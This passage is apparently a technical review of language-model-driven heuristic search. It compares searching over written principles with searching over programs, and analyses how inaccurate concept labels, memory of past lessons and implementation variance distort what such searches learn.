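The search system in *Back to the Beginning of Heuristic Design* (Nguyen, Bui and colleagues, 2026) relies most heavily on descriptions. The main entries in its archive are written principles. The model proposes a principle and writes a program from it, and the evaluator's score for the program becomes the principle's score. The search then selects, combines and modifies principles instead of programs.

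They adapted two existing systems to work this way and compared them with the originals on routing problems, such as finding a short tour through many cities. Across twelve combinations of problem and size, the average rank among eight variants (1 is best) improved from 6.33 to 2.08 for one system and from 5.12 to 3.04 for the other. A version that searched over principles and programs together often did better still, and ranked first in two of three groups of tasks outside routing, so combining words and code worked well here, as it did in Evolution of Heuristics.

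Nguyen and colleagues also give a mathematical account of the trade-off. For an idealised search that finds the best principle K on n training problems, they show that

expected excess loss ≤ δ + √(I / 2n)

The excess loss is how much worse the resulting program performs on new problems than the best possible program. I is the mutual information between K and the training problems, which measures how closely the choice of principle depends on those particular problems. It tends to be small for a short, general principle, which therefore overfits less. Searching over words adds the term δ, the largest loss that can result from replacing a program with the standard program for its principle. If two programs follow the same principle but one performs far better because of a well-chosen constant, δ is large. Pelleriti and colleagues found that tuning constants alone could match many late improvements,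 which suggests that δ can be considerable.

The derivation also assumes that there is no description gap, so that turning a principle into a program and reading it back gives the original principle. When there is a gap, the search can give a principle the score of a program that doesn't follow it, much as Camyla's fixed grid nearly discredited adaptive tokenization. The experiments don't measure how often this happened. The good results suggest that the gaps were not serious enough to ruin the search, or that a principle can be useful as a prompt even when the code departs from it.

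In one experiment, the search relied even more on what the model had written. It evaluated only half of its candidates but let the others influence later principles, without scores that might have exposed bad ideas. Progress during the search was slower, but on the largest test problems the excess tour length fell from 0.96% to 0.87%. Nguyen and colleagues think that fewer evaluations reduced overfitting.

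### People choosing from descriptions

Descriptions also influence people who supervise a search. In *EvoMaestro*, Liang, He and colleagues (2026) asked eight engineers and researchers to explore a ShinkaEvolve run with 50 programs. The participants complained that they could not tell from the code and scores which idea each program used. Two of them said the model's descriptions of its changes were the most helpful information, once they found them in the interface. The team then built a tool that shows each program's strategy and lets people suggest changes, merge programs or ban unpromising lines of descent.

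A person who bans a line because of its description runs the same risk as an automated search, and can do more damage with one decision. The tool also shows explanations of the code itself, which a careful user can compare with the stated intention. One expert on the research team had already done a rough version of this with the older interface by routinely copying programs into ChatGPT and asking what the idea was.

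## How can the gap between labels and programs be modelled mathematically?

Nobody knows every technique used by each program in a real archive, so it is hard to measure how much wrong labels distort what a search learns. A mathematical model avoids this problem by starting from an invented list of techniques that is true by definition. Leleu and colleagues simulate a search in which the labels omit some of the true concepts. Nguyen and colleagues treat a description as a summary that loses detail, and work out when a search over summaries can still do well.

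### A simulated search with known concepts

Leleu and colleagues' simulation contains no language model and no code. A program is simply a set of concepts from a tree like the real system's. The simulation has five parts:

1. It grows a random tree of concepts. A concept at depth d has 5e^(−0.9d) concepts directly below it on average, which is 5 for the root and about 2 for each concept in the next layer. The settings imply about 27 concepts per tree on average.
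2. It gives each concept v a hidden value w(v) from a normal distribution centred on zero, so about half of the concepts raise a program's score and half lower it.
3. It scores a program x by adding the values of its true concepts and a little random noise: y(x) = Σ w(v) + ε.
4. It shows the learner an incomplete copy of the program's concepts. Each true concept stays in the copy with probability r and disappears with probability 1 − r.
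5. It makes a child by keeping each of the parent's true concepts with probability 0.75 and adding new ones, 1.5 on average. Most of these come from nearby in the tree, and the rest come from anywhere.

Suppose a program actually uses local search (value 0.5), annealing (0.9) and a random start (−0.6), so its score is about 0.8. If the copy omits annealing, the learner is given that score for a program that appears to use only local search and a random start. Its estimate of the random start's value will then include some of annealing's value.

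The simulation represents a description gap by making the score depend on what the program really uses while giving the learner only the labels. The learner uses these labels to choose parents in the same way as the real system.

### How well the learner recovers the truth

Because the simulation knows each program's true concepts, Leleu and colleagues could compare what the search learned with what it should have learned. As before, η⁺ and η⁻ are a concept's rates among good and bad programs. From the labels, the learner calculates the log ratio:

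log(η⁺/η⁻)

The researchers compared this with a reference value that they calculated from the true concepts, the log-odds difference:

log(η⁺/(1 − η⁺)) − log(η⁻/(1 − η⁻))

They calculated the reference value from a random sample of possible programs, using a fixed cutoff between good and bad, so it does not depend on which programs a particular search explored.

Leleu and colleagues report strong agreement between the two sets of values. They conclude that the search recovers both the structure of the tree and the relative usefulness of its concepts. The evidence is a scatter plot, and the text does not give a correlation coefficient.

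The two measures would differ somewhat even if every label were correct. They always have the same sign but can rank concepts differently. A concept in 90% of good programs and 60% of bad ones has a log ratio of 0.41 and a log-odds difference of 1.79. For a concept in 20% and 10%, the values are 0.69 and 0.81. The second concept therefore scores higher on the learner's measure, the log ratio, but lower on the reference, the log-odds difference. Small samples and the search's preference for certain parents also create differences, so the scatter in the plot is not a measure of label errors.

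In the simulation, concept-guided selection also beat the simpler ways of choosing parents, and the curves resembled those from searches with a real language model. Some of this resemblance is built in, because Leleu and colleagues fitted the shape of the tree to a language model's concept trees and chose the settings for making children so that the simulated search would behave like the real one.

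### What the simulation leaves out

The simulation includes only one kind of label error, a missed concept. Leleu and colleagues mention that spurious concepts could be added, but they didn't add any. Their list of settings doesn't include a value for r, and none of their reported experiments varies it. Readers therefore can't tell whether the strong agreement came from labels that were 95% or 50% complete.

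The score is also simpler than a real one. Two programs with the same concepts get the same score, apart from noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, so a well-tuned annealing program has no advantage over a badly tuned one. Pelleriti and colleagues' experiments with numerical constants suggest that this leaves out a lot. The score adds the concepts' values, so concepts can't work better in combination. The learner ignores combinations too, so the simulation omits a difficulty that the learner would face on real tasks.

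Two further simplifications limit the harm that wrong labels can do to the simulated search. First, the learner uses the same tree of concepts that generated the programs, so it never has one name for two techniques or two names for one technique. Second, children inherit the parent's true concepts, whereas a real model works from a prompt that may contain false labels. In the simulation, a wrong label can therefore affect which parent the search picks, but not what happens to that parent's code.

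### A formula for other errors

It takes only a little algebra to work out what other errors would do to the learned values. Suppose a share η of the programs in a group uses a concept. The labelling model detects it in a share s of the programs that use it, and wrongly reports it in a share f of those that don't. The share of programs with the label is then

q = sη + f(1 − η)

Medical researchers use the same formula for records that misclassify patients. In *Use of diagnostic likelihood ratio of outcome to evaluate misclassification bias*, η is the true risk of a disease, s is the sensitivity of the method that identifies patients, and f is one minus its specificity.

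The table applies the formula to invented archives. Each concept is directly below the root, and the calculations ignore the smoothing constants and assume many programs. The last column shows how many times as likely the search is to pick a program with the label as an otherwise identical program without it.

| Case | Good programs labelled | Bad programs labelled | Log ratio | Log-odds difference | Advantage in selection |
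|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Useful concept, perfect labels | 80% | 30% | 0.98 | 2.23 | 9.3 |
| Same concept, 40% of labels missing | 48% | 18% | 0.98 | 1.44 | 4.2 |
| Same, plus spurious labels on 20% of non-users | 52% | 32% | 0.49 | 0.83 | 2.3 |
| Useless concept, easier to detect in good programs | 45% | 25% | 0.59 | 0.90 | 2.5 |
| One label for a useful and a harmful technique | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

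### Missing labels

When 40% of the labels disappear at random, s is 0.6 in both groups and f is zero. The labelled shares fall from 80% and 30% to 48% and 18%, but their ratio does not change, because s cancels:

sη⁺ / sη⁻ = η⁺ / η⁻

The log-odds difference does change, because it also depends on the programs without the label. With perfect labels, none of those programs used the concept, but now 62% of the good ones and 15% of the bad ones do. A missing label is therefore weaker evidence against a program, and the advantage of having the label falls from 9.3 to 4.2.

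*Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018) surveys methods for problems where an example without a label may be a true negative or a positive that nobody labelled. Learning from such data requires assumptions about how the labels were assigned, the data, or both. In the example, a labelled share of 48% could mean that 80% of good programs use the concept and the model detects it in 60% of them. It could also mean that 48% use it and the model detects every case, and we can't tell which is true from the labels alone.

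Missing labels also make the log ratio noisier. With 100 good and 100 bad programs, its standard error rises from about 0.16 to 0.24, so the search would need more than twice as many programs to estimate the ratio equally well.

Leleu and colleagues compared the log ratio with the truth. Randomly missing labels don't change this ratio on average, so the strong agreement they found is roughly what the algebra predicts for any r above zero, given enough programs. The agreement is good evidence that the learning method works when the labels contain no other errors, but it hardly tests how well the method tolerates bad labels.

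After dropping concepts, the simulation adjusts the copy so that every remaining concept has all the concepts above it, but the paper doesn't specify how. If the simulation deletes everything below a missing concept, s still cancels at every level. If it puts the missing concept back whenever something below it survives, broad concepts become easier to detect in programs that use more of the specific concepts below them.

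For example, suppose half of the good programs and half of the bad ones use local search. The good programs that use it all use annealing too, which is below local search in the tree, and none of the bad ones do. With r = 0.6, a good program that uses local search loses that label only if both labels disappear, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. A bad program that uses it loses the label with probability 0.4. The label then appears on 42% of all good programs and 30% of all bad ones, so local search gets a log ratio of 0.34 when the true value is zero.

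### Spurious labels

Spurious labels reduce the log ratio rather than cancelling out of it. In the third row of the table, the labelling model still misses the concept in 40% of the programs that use it, and also reports it in 20% of the programs that don't. More bad programs than good ones lack the concept, so bad programs receive more spurious labels, and the log ratio falls by half, from 0.98 to 0.49.

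If both error rates are the same for good and bad programs, then

q⁺ − q⁻ = (s − f)(η⁺ − η⁻)

In this example, s − f is 0.4, so the difference between the groups shrinks from 50 percentage points to 20. A useful concept will still look useful as long as the model is more likely to apply the label to a program that uses the concept than to one that doesn't. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* describes this weakening as the usual effect of errors that are equally likely in both groups, though there are exceptions.

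Labelling errors obscure rare concepts more, because false labels can easily outnumber true ones. If 10% of good programs and 2% of bad ones use a concept, it is five times as common among the good ones. With the same error rates as before, its label appears on 24% of good programs and 20.8% of bad ones, a ratio of 1.15. A search guided by these labels would probably miss the concept, even though it should find rare techniques that work well.

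*Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* also found more bias in simulations with false positives than in those with only missed cases. It compared the estimated odds ratio for vaccination with the true one, so a result of 1 means no bias. When cases were missed equally often in vaccinated and unvaccinated people and there were no false positives, the median result was between 1.01 and 1.03. When 1% of people without the disease were recorded as having it, the median ranged from 1.08 to 1.38, although in some of these scenarios cases were also detected at different rates in the two groups.

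### When detection depends on quality

In the fourth row, half of the good programs and half of the bad ones use a concept, so its use doesn't predict quality. But the labelling model detects the concept in 90% of the good programs that use it and only 50% of the bad ones. The label therefore appears on 45% of all good programs and 25% of all bad ones, and the search learns to favour it.

When there are no spurious labels, the observed log ratio is

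log(η⁺/η⁻) + log(s⁺/s⁻)

where s⁺ and s⁻ are the detection rates in good and bad programs. The second term is pure error. It doesn't shrink as the archive grows, so a longer search would only become more confident in the wrong value.

Such a difference in detection seems plausible. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, point out that labelled examples are often the more obviously positive ones. A clean, standard version of annealing is easier to recognise than a tangled one, and may also be more likely to work. The bias could also run the other way if the best programs use a technique in an unusual form that is harder to recognise. In the example where 80% of good programs and 30% of bad ones use the concept, detection rates of 30% in good programs and 80% in bad ones would put the label on 24% of each group, so a very useful concept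 would look useless.

This can happen even if the labelling model is not given the scores, because the quality of the code can affect both the score and the label. Bekker and colleagues found that allowing for this kind of bias improved their classifiers even when they did not know how the labels had been chosen. Allowing for it may therefore reduce the problem in a search too, even if the labelling model is not fully understood.

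### One name for two techniques

A label can also cover programs that work in opposite ways. In the last row, 50% of good programs and 10% of bad ones carry the annealing label and do use annealing. Another 20% of good programs and 60% of bad ones carry the label but use greedy search, like the invented program with the wrong acceptance test. The label therefore appears on 70% of each group.

Real annealing is five times as common among good programs as among bad ones, and greedy search mislabelled as annealing is three times as common among bad programs as among good ones. Because both share a label, the search weights them equally and estimates that annealing has no effect. Correct labels would let it strongly favour real annealing over greedy search.

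The opposite mistake, splitting one technique between two names, does less damage. Suppose the model randomly calls a technique "simulated annealing" half the time and "temperature-based acceptance" the other half. If a single label would appear on 80% of good programs and 30% of bad ones, as in the earlier example, each of the two labels appears on 40% of good programs and 15% of bad ones. The log ratio is still 0.98 for each, so the effect is like losing half of the labels.

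Leleu and colleagues' simulation never produces spurious labels or shared names, so it can't show their effect. It also gives every label the same chance of disappearing, so it can't show what happens when the labelling model detects a concept more easily in good programs, except perhaps through the adjustment to the tree. A real search couldn't identify these errors from its labels and scores either. A label on 70% of both groups could cover two opposing techniques or one useless technique, and the 45% and 25% in the fourth row could also come from a mildly useful concept with perfect labels.

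### Descriptions as lossy summaries

A true description can still omit details that matter. Nguyen and colleagues represent this loss with the distortion term, δ, in the bound for searches over written principles.

The model uses two maps. The abstraction map κ takes a program θ and returns the principle it follows, κ(θ). The realisation map g takes a principle K and returns one standard program, g(K). Applying κ and then g replaces a program θ with g(κ(θ)), the standard program for its principle.

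Let L(θ) be a program's average loss on new problems, on a scale from 0 to 1. The distortion is then

δ = sup over θ of [L(g(κ(θ))) − L(θ)]

where "sup" means the maximum, or the limit that the values approach if there is no maximum. Suppose a finely tuned annealing program has a loss of 0.12, and the standard program for the same principle has a loss of 0.20. This pair gives a distortion of 0.08, and δ is at least that large.

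The bound's other term contains the mutual information between the training problems and the result of the search. It is zero if the search returns the same principle whatever the problems are. Measured in nats, it can't exceed the natural logarithm of the number of possible results, so it is at most ln 7 ≈ 1.9 nats for a search that chooses among seven principles.

Let L* be the lowest possible loss and n the number of training problems. For a search over principles that returns K̂, the bound is

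average loss − L* ≤ δ + √(I(K̂; D) / 2n)

Nguyen and colleagues prove a matching bound, without the distortion, for a search over programs that returns θ̂:

average loss − L* ≤ √(I(θ̂; D) / 2n)

Here D is the training set and I is the mutual information. Both bounds assume each search finds the option with the lowest loss on the training problems.

### Why the bound holds

Let θ* be the best possible program and K* = κ(θ*) its principle. The excess loss of the returned program, g(K̂), is the sum of four differences:

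1. The loss of g(K̂) on new problems minus its loss on the training problems. This is overfitting, and on average it is at most √(I/2n).
2. The training loss of g(K̂) minus that of g(K*). This is zero or negative, because the search picked the principle with the lowest training loss.
3. The training loss of g(K*) minus its loss on new problems. This averages zero, because K* does not depend on the training problems.
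4. The loss of g(K*) on new problems minus that of θ*. This is at most δ, by definition.

Only the first needs a substantial argument. If someone chooses a program before seeing the training problems, its average loss on n of them will usually be close to its true loss. A search chooses afterwards, so it may pick a program that happens to suit those problems. Mutual information limits how far this choice can push the average. For any positive number λ, the average overfitting is at most

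I/λ + λ/(8n)

The bound is smallest at λ = √(8nI), where it equals √(I/2n). *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms* (2017) established bounds of this general type, and Nguyen and colleagues apply one to losses between 0 and 1.

The fourth step uses the distortion of only one program, θ*. The bound would therefore still hold if δ were defined as the loss from replacing θ* alone. That loss could be much smaller than the worst case over all programs.

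The proof also does not depend on principles being written in words. Since each principle leads to one standard program, searching over principles is mathematically the same as searching over a limited set of programs. Any other way of limiting the set would give a bound of the same form. Using words helps here only if the resulting set is small and still contains a good program.

### A worked example

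Suppose a search has 100 training problems. Its choice of principle carries 2 nats of information about them, while a search over programs would carry 18. For comparison, 2 nats is the most that a choice among about seven options can carry, and 18 nats is the most for a choice among about 66 million. The information terms are

- √(2/200) = 0.10 for principles
- √(18/200) = 0.30 for programs.

The search over principles has the lower bound if δ, the amount the standard programs lose, is below 0.20, and the search over programs has it if δ is above 0.20. More training problems also favour the search over programs. With 10,000 problems and the same amounts of information, the terms shrink to 0.01 and 0.03, so the search over principles has the lower bound only if δ is below 0.02.

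These are upper bounds, so a smaller bound does not guarantee a smaller loss. With δ = 0.05, the bounds are 0.15 for principles and 0.30 for programs, but the actual excess losses could be 0.08 and 0.02, which would make the search over programs better. A search over principles is also likely to carry less information because it has fewer options, but the mathematics does not guarantee this.

Real searches also rarely find the best option, even on the training problems. Nguyen and colleagues give a version of each bound with an extra term, η, for how far the training loss is, on average, above the best achievable. This term can favour either method. A search over programs can in principle reach better solutions, but it may stop further from the best one.

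### What a false description does to the bound

Nguyen and colleagues assume that there is no description gap, which can be written κ(g(K)) = K, but none of the four steps in the proof uses this assumption. The bound holds even if no program matches its principle, provided that a given principle always leads to the same program.

Suppose that whenever its principle calls for annealing, a model writes the greedy program with the wrong acceptance test. The search then gives the annealing principle the greedy program's score, and may return that principle as the winner. Apart from overfitting, the program is as good as its score on the training problems suggests, so the bound still applies. But the principle is a false account of why the program works. Anyone who gave the principle to a model that implemented annealing correctly would get a program the search never tested.

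The more serious problem for the bound is that models don't always write the same program from a principle. If a search generates 20 programs from each principle and keeps the best, it also chooses among those 20. This choice can add at most log 20 ≈ 3.0 nats, which would raise the information term for principles in the worked example from 0.10 to about 0.16. The extra programs might also reduce the distortion, since one of them could be better than the standard program.

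### Do the experiments fit the theory?

The main experiments compare the final performance of the two methods. Nguyen and colleagues gave both methods the same number of evaluations and model calls, so the comparison is a fair test of which works better. It tests the explanation less directly, because the main experiments don't estimate δ or the mutual information.

If both searches found their best option, the search over programs would do at least as well on the training problems as the search over principles, because its options include every standard program. Principles could then do better only on new problems. In practice, searching over principles usually gave better training results too. On four synthetic optimisation problems, each tested with two search systems, principles did better in all eight comparisons in training and in seven on new problems. In the exception, principles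 had a smaller gap from the best result than programs in training (0.01% against 0.05%) but a larger one on new problems (0.30% against 0.05%), which is the reverse of what less overfitting would produce.

Much of the advantage may therefore come from finding good programs sooner, which would make η smaller. A written principle may help the model make large, sensible changes that are hard to make by editing code. This is consistent with the theory, although the theory does not explain why it would happen.

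Other results fit the overfitting account better. On one protein-engineering task, two versions of the search system ReEvo, one using principles and the other using programs, matched the best training result. On new data, the gap was 0.10% for principles and 3.32% for programs.

The experiment that evaluated only half of the candidates also at least partly supports it. Nguyen and colleagues show that if each evaluation reveals no more than a fixed amount of information about the training problems, halving the number of evaluations halves the limit on the mutual information. Lowering this limit from 18 nats to 9 would reduce the information term in the worked example from 0.30 to 0.21.

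ReEvo's search over principles did better on new routing problems of all three sizes tested when its evaluations were halved. On problems with 200 to 499 cities, for example, the excess tour length fell from 1.48% to 1.25%. The same change improved the search over programs only slightly on two sizes and made it worse on the smallest, where the excess rose from 2.23% to 2.42%. Less overfitting should help both kinds of search, so it can't account for the whole difference. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that an unscored principle can still guide the search, while an unscored program is less informative.

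To test whether the result of one search could help another, they also put the final principle or program from one routing problem into every prompt of a search on a different one. Principles usually transferred better than programs, but transfer often did not help. Adding a principle from another problem worsened ReEvo's average rank from 2.08 to 4.67, while the other system's rank improved slightly, from 3.04 to 2.83. Transfer helped most on a delivery problem where vehicles need not return to the depot. For 100 customers, the transferred principle reduced the gap from 4.65% to zero.

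Nguyen and colleagues think searching over principles is limited mainly by the accuracy of the abstraction. Their results vary by problem, which fits this view. In one test with 500 cities, the search produced functions to guide a neural network that plans tours. When the cities formed several clusters, the excess tour length was 11.2% with a search over principles and 15.1% with a search over programs. When the cities formed two dense groups joined by a narrow bridge, it was 17.0% for principles and 15.8% for programs. The researchers note that a poor crossing of the bridge can make the whole tour much longer, so a general principle may leave out too much in this case.

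## What happens to a search when its labels are wrong?

A wrong label can change which programs the search builds on, how varied the archive appears, what the system carries into later runs, and which idea gets credit for a success. It can't change a program's score, because the evaluator runs only the code. How much a wrong label matters depends on how many evaluations the search can spare, how good the evaluator is, and whether people use the labels for anything besides finding the highest score.

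### Picking the wrong parents

In the earlier example, 80% of the good programs and 30% of the bad ones use a helpful concept, and 40% of its labels are missing. In the search built by Leleu and colleagues, a labelled program is about 4.2 times as likely to become a parent as an unlabelled one with the same code. The search also picks 15% of its parents at random, which lowers this ratio to about 3.4 in an archive of 100 good and 100 bad programs.

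When a concept is harmful, a missing label makes a program that uses it more likely to become a parent. If 30% of the good programs and 80% of the bad ones use the concept, an unlabelled program is 4.2 times as likely to become a parent as an identical program with the label.

One of these two errors harms the search more than the other. The table shows how often the search would pick a parent that uses the concept, in the same invented archive and without the smoothing constants.

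| Concept | Random picks | Perfect labels | 40% of labels missing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Helpful | 55% | 86% | 75% |
| Harmful | 55% | 18% | 42% |

Missing labels remove about a third of the search's advantage over random picking for the helpful concept, and about two-thirds for the harmful one. The loss is larger for the harmful concept because the search can favour a concept after finding only some of the programs that use it, but has to recognise nearly all of them to avoid it. Any it misses look like programs that don't use the concept. This is a problem for the method because, according to Leleu and colleagues, its gains come mainly from learning what to avoid.

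A wrong label may not last, because the model labels every child afresh. But a child inherits much of its parent's code, so a model that missed an unusual form of annealing in the parent will probably miss it in the child too. The search may also use a turn trying to add annealing to a program that already has it.

Random picks limit the damage from wrong labels. Leleu and colleagues varied the share of concept-guided picks on three tasks, using OpenAI's o4-mini. Average scores peaked at an intermediate share, which differed by task. Some random picks evidently help, but the experiment can't show whether wrong labels are part of the reason.

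### Every program still gets a score

Someone who builds these searches could fairly reply that wrong labels don't invalidate the result. The evaluator scores every child, whatever label its parent had, and the search returns the program with the highest score. Wrong labels waste evaluations, but they can't give a bad packing a high score. A false label can even help if the model applies it consistently, for example if it uses "simulated annealing" for the programs that start from a hexagonal grid.

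There is also evidence that written descriptions can work well in a search that selects them by score. In *ELMER*, Siper, Khalifa and Togelius (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to edit written descriptions of a policy (a rule for how to act) and turn them into programs. Across 252 searches with fixed budgets, searching over natural language reached the highest score on tests not used in the search. A search can reach a high score even if some descriptions don't match their programs, so the result supports the reply but doesn't show that the descriptions were accurate.

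Wrong labels matter much less in long searches than in short ones. Suppose that 2% of the children of parents without the harmful concept set a new record, and that no other children do. After 25 evaluations, the chance of at least one record is 34% with perfect labels, 25% with 40% of labels missing and 20% with random picks. After 500 evaluations, it is about 99% or higher in all three cases. The main experiments by Leleu and colleagues had 25 iterations, so wrong labels could have mattered there. In a search with thousands of evaluations, the same errors might only delay a record, though the delay could matter if each evaluation is expensive.

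### Different words for the same program

Some searches use descriptions to keep the archive varied. One of them, SeaEvo (Luo and colleagues), can count one idea as two if the descriptions use different words for it.

It is unclear how often this happens. The closest experiment is in *Mutation Without Variation* (Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky, 2026), where language models modified small programs that steer an agent around a grid. Each chain of modifications ran for 300 steps and accepted every valid change, so scores played no part. The researchers reduced each program to a skeleton that kept its loops and conditions but dropped details such as whether the agent turned left or right.

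In 87% of the 150 main chains, the model produced fewer than 20 different skeletons. Conventional random mutation, which replaces part of a program with a randomly generated piece, produced about 143 skeletons. Chains prompted for "a small mutation" averaged 1.7 skeletons, while those prompted for "exploratory modifications" averaged 140. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as 6 programs with a single skeleton, and GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced as many as 225 skeletons, although the model comparison had only one chain for each model and prompt.

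The experiment shows that superficial changes to code can hide a repeated structure. It can't show that different descriptions hide the same behaviour, because the programs had no descriptions and the researchers did not measure how the programs behaved. Two programs with the same skeleton may also behave very differently, since turning left instead of right can send the agent into a wall.

Even accurate descriptions can make a search look more varied than it is. In one run examined by Pelleriti and colleagues, the model changed an annealing program's cooling rate from 0.99992 to 0.99988, and four iterations later it restored the exact line it had deleted. It then deleted and restored the line again. "Faster cooling" and "slower cooling" would accurately describe these edits, and a summary of the archive could list them as two directions the search had explored, even though that part of the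 program had returned to where it started.

### Lessons that outlive the run

In most systems, a wrong description stays in the archive of one run, but a system with long-term memory can pass it on to later runs. *EvoMem* (Volkov, Khrulkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory that collects ideas from finished runs and offers them as advice in later ones, including runs on other tasks.

During a run, the model records a short description of each change and, where available, a reason for it. After the run, a model turns these records into about 100 general ideas, and a filter selects about 13 of them for the memory. The filter favours ideas that improved on the best parent, rarely led to worse descendants, and showed some other sign of value, such as spreading to later successful programs. In a new run, the system adds up to three relevant ideas to each prompt.

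The filter checks whether scores rose after a change, but not whether the description of the change is true. The invented greedy program could pass it easily. Its hexagonal grid would raise the score, but the recorded idea would be "use simulated annealing". A later run would then receive that advice along with a record of a score increase that annealing did not cause.

Code can match the retrieved advice only loosely, as one published example shows. For a hexagon-packing task, the system retrieved advice to use basin hopping (repeated jumps followed by local improvement), simulated annealing and temperature-dependent repulsive forces. The summary of what the new program added lists starting layouts on a hexagonal lattice, random jitter and a relaxation step that accounts for the boundary. The jitter may be part of basin hopping, but neither annealing nor a temperature appears in the summary.

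EvoMem also keeps statistics on how well each idea works. When a prompt contains an idea, the system credits the idea with

Δf = f(child) − max f(parents)

where f is the score and the maximum is over the child's parents. If the best parent scored 2.80 and the child scores 2.85, every idea in the prompt gets a credit of 0.05.

An automated audit by Volkov and colleagues compared child programs with their parents and found that the children had adopted only 4.05% of the retrieved ideas. Only 136 of 1,442 programs had adopted any. An idea might still influence a program in a way that the audit missed, but most of the credit recorded for these ideas probably belongs to something else. The harm is limited for now, because EvoMem retrieves ideas by how well they match the task and the program. If a system ranked ideas by this credit instead, the rankings would often reflect coincidence.

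The memory improved the final result by an average of 6.4% across nine groups of tasks. Volkov and colleagues also tested it on packing 32 circles, with five runs for each version. The average sum of radii was 2.934 with the full memory, 2.815 without it, and 2.822 with ideas picked from it at random. Irrelevant advice therefore did no visible harm on average.

That result fits the researchers' version of the safeguard argument, which is that the model can ignore the memory's advice and the evaluator still scores whatever the model writes. But a false lesson is more dangerous than an irrelevant one, because the system can filter out advice about the wrong task, while a false account of what worked on a similar task will look relevant. No version of the experiment used deliberately false lessons.

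Averages can also hide very poor runs. A version that retrieved ideas without the full ranking step matched the best known result of 2.937 in one run but reached only 2.443 in another. The worst run without memory reached 2.739. With only five runs, the low result may be chance, but bad advice may also occasionally ruin a run.

### Labels for 10,000 edits

Pelleriti and colleagues provide the best evidence on how labels relate to credit in real searches. Their dataset, EvoTrace, contains 121 runs in which five models wrote code for six mathematical tasks and ten programming contest tasks. Each run had 100 iterations, and the dataset records more than 10,000 edits. A companion tool, EvoReplay, can rerun any point in a search under changed conditions.

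A language model gave each edit one or more of nine labels: hyperparameter tuning (changing constants), local refinement, architectural change, composition (adding a component), efficiency, bug fix, pruning, refactor (reorganising code without changing what it does) and external dependency (adding or removing a software library). To check the labels, the first author labelled 200 edits without seeing the model's answers. Their labels matched exactly for 74.5% of these edits. The average kappa was 0.77, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

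This is good agreement for such a task, but the person and the model still disagreed about at least one label on a quarter of the edits. The level of agreement may also be somewhat overstated, because the checker had proposed the first version of the labels, and all 200 edits came from three runs.

The check failed for one label, external dependency, which also appears to be the most valuable. The odds that an edit with this label improved the score were 3.58 times the odds for edits without it. For example, if 20% of edits without the label improved the score, 47% of edits with it would. This ratio comes from only 104 edits. The next highest ratios were 1.61 for efficiency and 1.55 for architectural change, so a search that learned from these labels would put the most weight on the least reliable one. A short script that looks for changes to a program's import lines could probably label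 these edits better than a language model does.

One published example suggests another error. The edit that Pelleriti and colleagues chose as the clearest refactor moves a type definition above the code that uses it, and the score rises by 9,248 points. A change that preserves behaviour should not do that. The program is in C++, which generally requires a type's definition to come before such code, so the program probably failed to compile before the edit, and the edit fixed a bug. A search that relied on the label would count the gain as evidence that refactoring can raise scores by thousands of points.

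Hyperparameter tuning was the most common label, but edits with that label were not among the most valuable on average. The easy, frequent edits were largely different from the useful ones.

### Credit that belongs to the constants

Even when a label is correct, the algorithm it names can also be credited with an improvement that came from something else, such as the program's constants. In the tuning experiment by Pelleriti and colleagues, 22 of 36 mid-run programs improved when only their constants changed, 8 stayed the same and 6 got worse. A language model chose which constants to tune, typically six per program.

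In one run on placing points in a triangle, the best score after 100 iterations was 0.521. Tuning a program from the middle of that run raised its score to 0.886, an increase of at least 70%. The program's techniques did not change, so its concept labels would have stayed the same. A search that compares labels with scores would attribute such a difference to whatever concepts happened to distinguish the well-tuned programs from the others.

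Pelleriti and colleagues also tested whether breakthroughs are repeatable. For each of 36 points where a run had reached a new best score, they gave a model the original prompt ten more times. The new programs usually ran without errors, but their text almost never matched that of the original program. At the median, the new programs recovered 76% of the original score, and the researchers conclude that the gain is broadly reproducible.

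The 76% does not establish that, because it compares whole scores, not gains. If a parent scores 0.90 and its child scores 1.00, a new program that scores 0.76 is worse than the parent and has kept none of the gain. In one of the researchers' examples, the new programs recovered 96% of the score even though they had fallen back to the parent's level. A breakthrough may therefore depend on details that the prompt doesn't specify, and a short label would specify even fewer of them.

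### Is it the idea or the program?

A search could reduce this problem by implementing each idea several times before judging it. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured how much a single selected program overstates how well its idea works. The ideas were ways to improve a standard classifier, such as filtering its input features. They kept the written specification of each idea fixed and had models write separate programs for it. The study covers 3,048 attempts on 31 tasks.

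The main comparison used 18 tasks with four ideas each. For each idea, models wrote five candidate programs and twelve more to estimate how well the idea works when implemented again. The researchers selected the idea whose five candidates had the best average, then compared the best of those candidates with the same idea's twelve other programs on separate test data. They ran the comparison once with strict limits on the model's work and once with a freer coding agent.

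| Average gain over the standard classifier, in accuracy points | Strict limits | Freer agent |
|---|---:|---:|
| Selected program | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Fresh programs for the same idea | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Difference | 0.38 | 0.45 |

An archive would overstate the idea's gain by more than this, because it stores the scores that the search used for selection. Those scores were 0.61 and 1.12 points higher than the fresh programs' average gain.

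The difference on a typical task was smaller than the averages, however. The median was only 0.031 points with strict limits and 0.024 with the freer agent. Ning and colleagues repeated the freer-agent analysis using only programs that a model judged faithful to the specification. The average difference was then 0.33 points, but removing a single task reduced it to 0.01.

Failed programs may account for some of the difference. The analysis counts a failure as a 10% loss of accuracy, so one failure among twelve fresh programs lowers the idea's average by about 0.8% of the classifier's accuracy. A program that won the selection has usually already run successfully. The risk that a new implementation will fail matters, but it is weak evidence about whether the idea is good.

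The study's primary tests compared ways of judging ideas to see whether any led to better choices. One compared judging an idea by a single program with judging it by the average of five, and the other compared using the best of three programs with using the average of three. Neither comparison showed a clear difference in either set-up, with p-values of at least 0.56 after adjustment for the number of tests. On these tasks, extra implementations did not reliably change which idea to prefer.

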